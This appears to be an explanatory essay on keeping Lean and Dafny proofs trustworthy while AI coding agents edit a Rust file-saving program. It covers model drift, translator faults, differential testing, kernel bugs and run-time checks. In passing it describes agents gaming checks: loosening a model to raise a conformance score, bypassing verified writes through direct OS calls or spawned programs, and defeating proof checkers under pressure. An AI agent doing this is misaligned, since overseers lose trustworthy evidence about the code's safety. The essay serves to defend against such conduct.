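*Lean Squad*, by Syme (2026), is a workflow in which agents study an existing codebase, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human work. On three codebases, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

Lean can prove theorems only about definitions in Lean, so a program in another language first needs a Lean model. Suppose the file-saving program is written in Rust and has a Lean model of `resolve`. If an agent makes the unsafe edit A in the Rust code but doesn't change the model, Lean will still accept the old proof, but the running program will write to `/etc/passwd`. Proving more theorems about the model would not prevent this, because none of them would apply to the Rust code.

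A tool can instead generate the model from the code after every edit, so nobody has to remember to update it. People then have to trust the translator. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) studied Hax, which translates Rust into F\* in 35 phases, and identified places where the translation changes the program's meaning. A property proved for the translated program may therefore be false for the original.

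Differential testing checks whether the model matches the real program by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers of Cedar, a language for access rules, send millions of random inputs to a Lean model and to the Rust code that customers use. They save a small set of useful inputs with each version and rerun it in continuous integration.

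If the two programs disagree on a fraction p of the inputs, n independent random tests all miss the difference with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With a million random tests, a disagreement that affects three inputs per million has about a 5% chance of going undetected, but one that affects a single input in ten million has about a 90% chance. The calculation also assumes that the random inputs resemble the ones that matter, and an attacker will look for inputs the tests don't include.

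Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch that such tests could easily miss. It involves a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When a program requests one byte at an astronomically large position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original text. A test that tried only positions near the end of a text would not have found this.

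Trail of Bits used Lean to prove both results, concluded that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The proof needed the `native_decide` tactic, which trusts compiled code. Lean lists this as an extra axiom, so a gate can reject such proofs. But an ordinary verified program that called the function could get the wrong text when it ran, even if its proof used no extra axiom. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days, and projects need a version later than 4.33.1 to get the fix.

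For a program that never produces a final output, developers can log what it does and check whether the model permits the same sequence of events. *SysMoBench* (2025) scores a model by

(logged kinds of action that occurred and matched the model) ÷ (all logged kinds of action).

If the file-saving program logs ten kinds of action and eight occur without a mismatch, the score is 0.8. An agent can raise this score by making the model more permissive. According to *Specula* (2026), agents that repair a model tend to remove its restrictions or copy details from the logs. A model that allowed writes to any folder would match every log of the file-saving program, so Specula also checks that the model still rules out behaviour that should be impossible.

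### Forcing every write through verified code

Edit D would fail if `export` could write only through verified code. Adding the precondition `Inside("/data", path)` to `write_file` partly enforces this, but a verifier checks preconditions only in the code it verifies. If `export` is in an unverified file, it can call `write_file` with any path.

A special type extends the protection to unverified callers:

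```
type DataPath    // only this file can create one

method data_path(name) returns (path: DataPath)
  ensures Inside("/data", path)
{ path := resolve("/data", name); }

method write_file(path: DataPath, data)
```

`export` receives the user's path as ordinary text, so passing it directly to `write_file` causes a compile error. The agent has to call `data_path` first, which applies the theorem. The root is fixed because otherwise an agent could have `export` call `resolve("/", "etc/passwd")` and get `/etc/passwd`, which is inside the root `/`.

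The agent can still call the operating system directly, as edit D does. A gate can block this with a rule that only the file containing `write_file` may use the library for writing to disk. But the rule would also have to cover every other route, since a new dependency may write files itself and an agent can start a separate program to copy the archive. A reviewer should therefore check each new dependency and each use of a function that starts other programs.

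### Tracking what each guarantee depends on

Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, offers a way to record how proofs, tests and other evidence combine. Someone writes down the properties that a change must preserve, which Goswami calls obligations, and the rules for deriving them. For a set of evidence S, let Cn(S) be everything that follows from S under the rules. The evidence is sufficient for a set of required properties R if

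R ⊆ Cn(S),

that is, if every required property follows from it. An assurance envelope is the cheapest set of evidence that meets this condition.

For the file-saving program, the main rule might be

(`resolve` is safe) and (every write uses `resolve`) ⇒ the program never writes outside `/data`,

provided that the assumptions about the compiler and the operating system hold. Before edit D, the proof supports the statement about `resolve` and a check of the program's calls supports the one about writes. After edit D, the check fails. The proof is as good as ever, but the conclusion no longer follows, and the gate would report that no sufficient evidence exists.

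The "and" is essential because one condition alone may not be enough. Goswami compared this method with a simpler one that treats any single condition as sufficient. The simpler method wrongly reported sufficient evidence on 135 of 267 artificial tasks. It was bound to fail on tasks that require several conditions together, so the figure mostly reflects how many of those the benchmark contains.

Goswami wrote the obligations and rules by hand and did not test which evidence stays valid when the code changes. A gate would need another method to determine this, such as Dafny's dependency checksums. Goswami's records also include the context in which evidence holds, such as the compiler, its options, the dependencies and the runtime. A gate could fingerprint these too and stop accepting a result when its context changes.

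Many of these results need only an automatic rerun. If a project upgrades its compiler, for example, the gate can repeat the tests and the comparison with the model. A person should review changes whose safety no test can determine, such as a switch to a dependency that writes files.

Verification also assumes that the proof checker is correct. After the Lean kernel bug of July 2026, Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, advised security-critical projects to recheck their existing proofs with the patched kernel. According to Lean's release notes, the bug could be exploited even when a project used comparator to check untrusted proofs. A second checker, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, but it also accepted Kumar's false proof, which exploited a different bug in nanoda at the same time. Independent checkers are good protection against accidents, but a determined attacker, or an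 agent under pressure to get a proof accepted, may defeat both.

A record of assumptions also can't include the ones nobody thought of. Some assumptions fail without any edit. For example, if a user with access to the server replaces `/data/ann` with a symbolic link, the code, the compiler and every fingerprint stay the same.

### Checking while the program runs

A run-time check can deal with the symbolic link. Just before writing, `write_file` looks up where the path really leads through the operating system. If it leads outside `/data`, the user gets an error and nothing is written. The check has to happen in the same step as opening the file. Otherwise, another program could swap the folder for a link between the check and the write.

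This check doesn't stop edit D, because `export` bypasses `write_file`. The operating system can stop it if the whole program runs under an account that may write only to `/data`. The restriction applies to `export`, the dependencies and any unverified code, whether or not anyone knew they could write files. This protection depends on the operating system and the account's settings, so agents that edit the program should not be able to change those settings.

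The operating system can enforce only rules that it can express. Suppose a stricter requirement lets each user write only to their own folder. The program serves everyone from the same account, which needs access to all the folders, so the operating system can't distinguish Ann's requests from Bob's or stop her from overwriting his files. The program's own code has to prevent that, and a proof about that code has to be rechecked after every edit.
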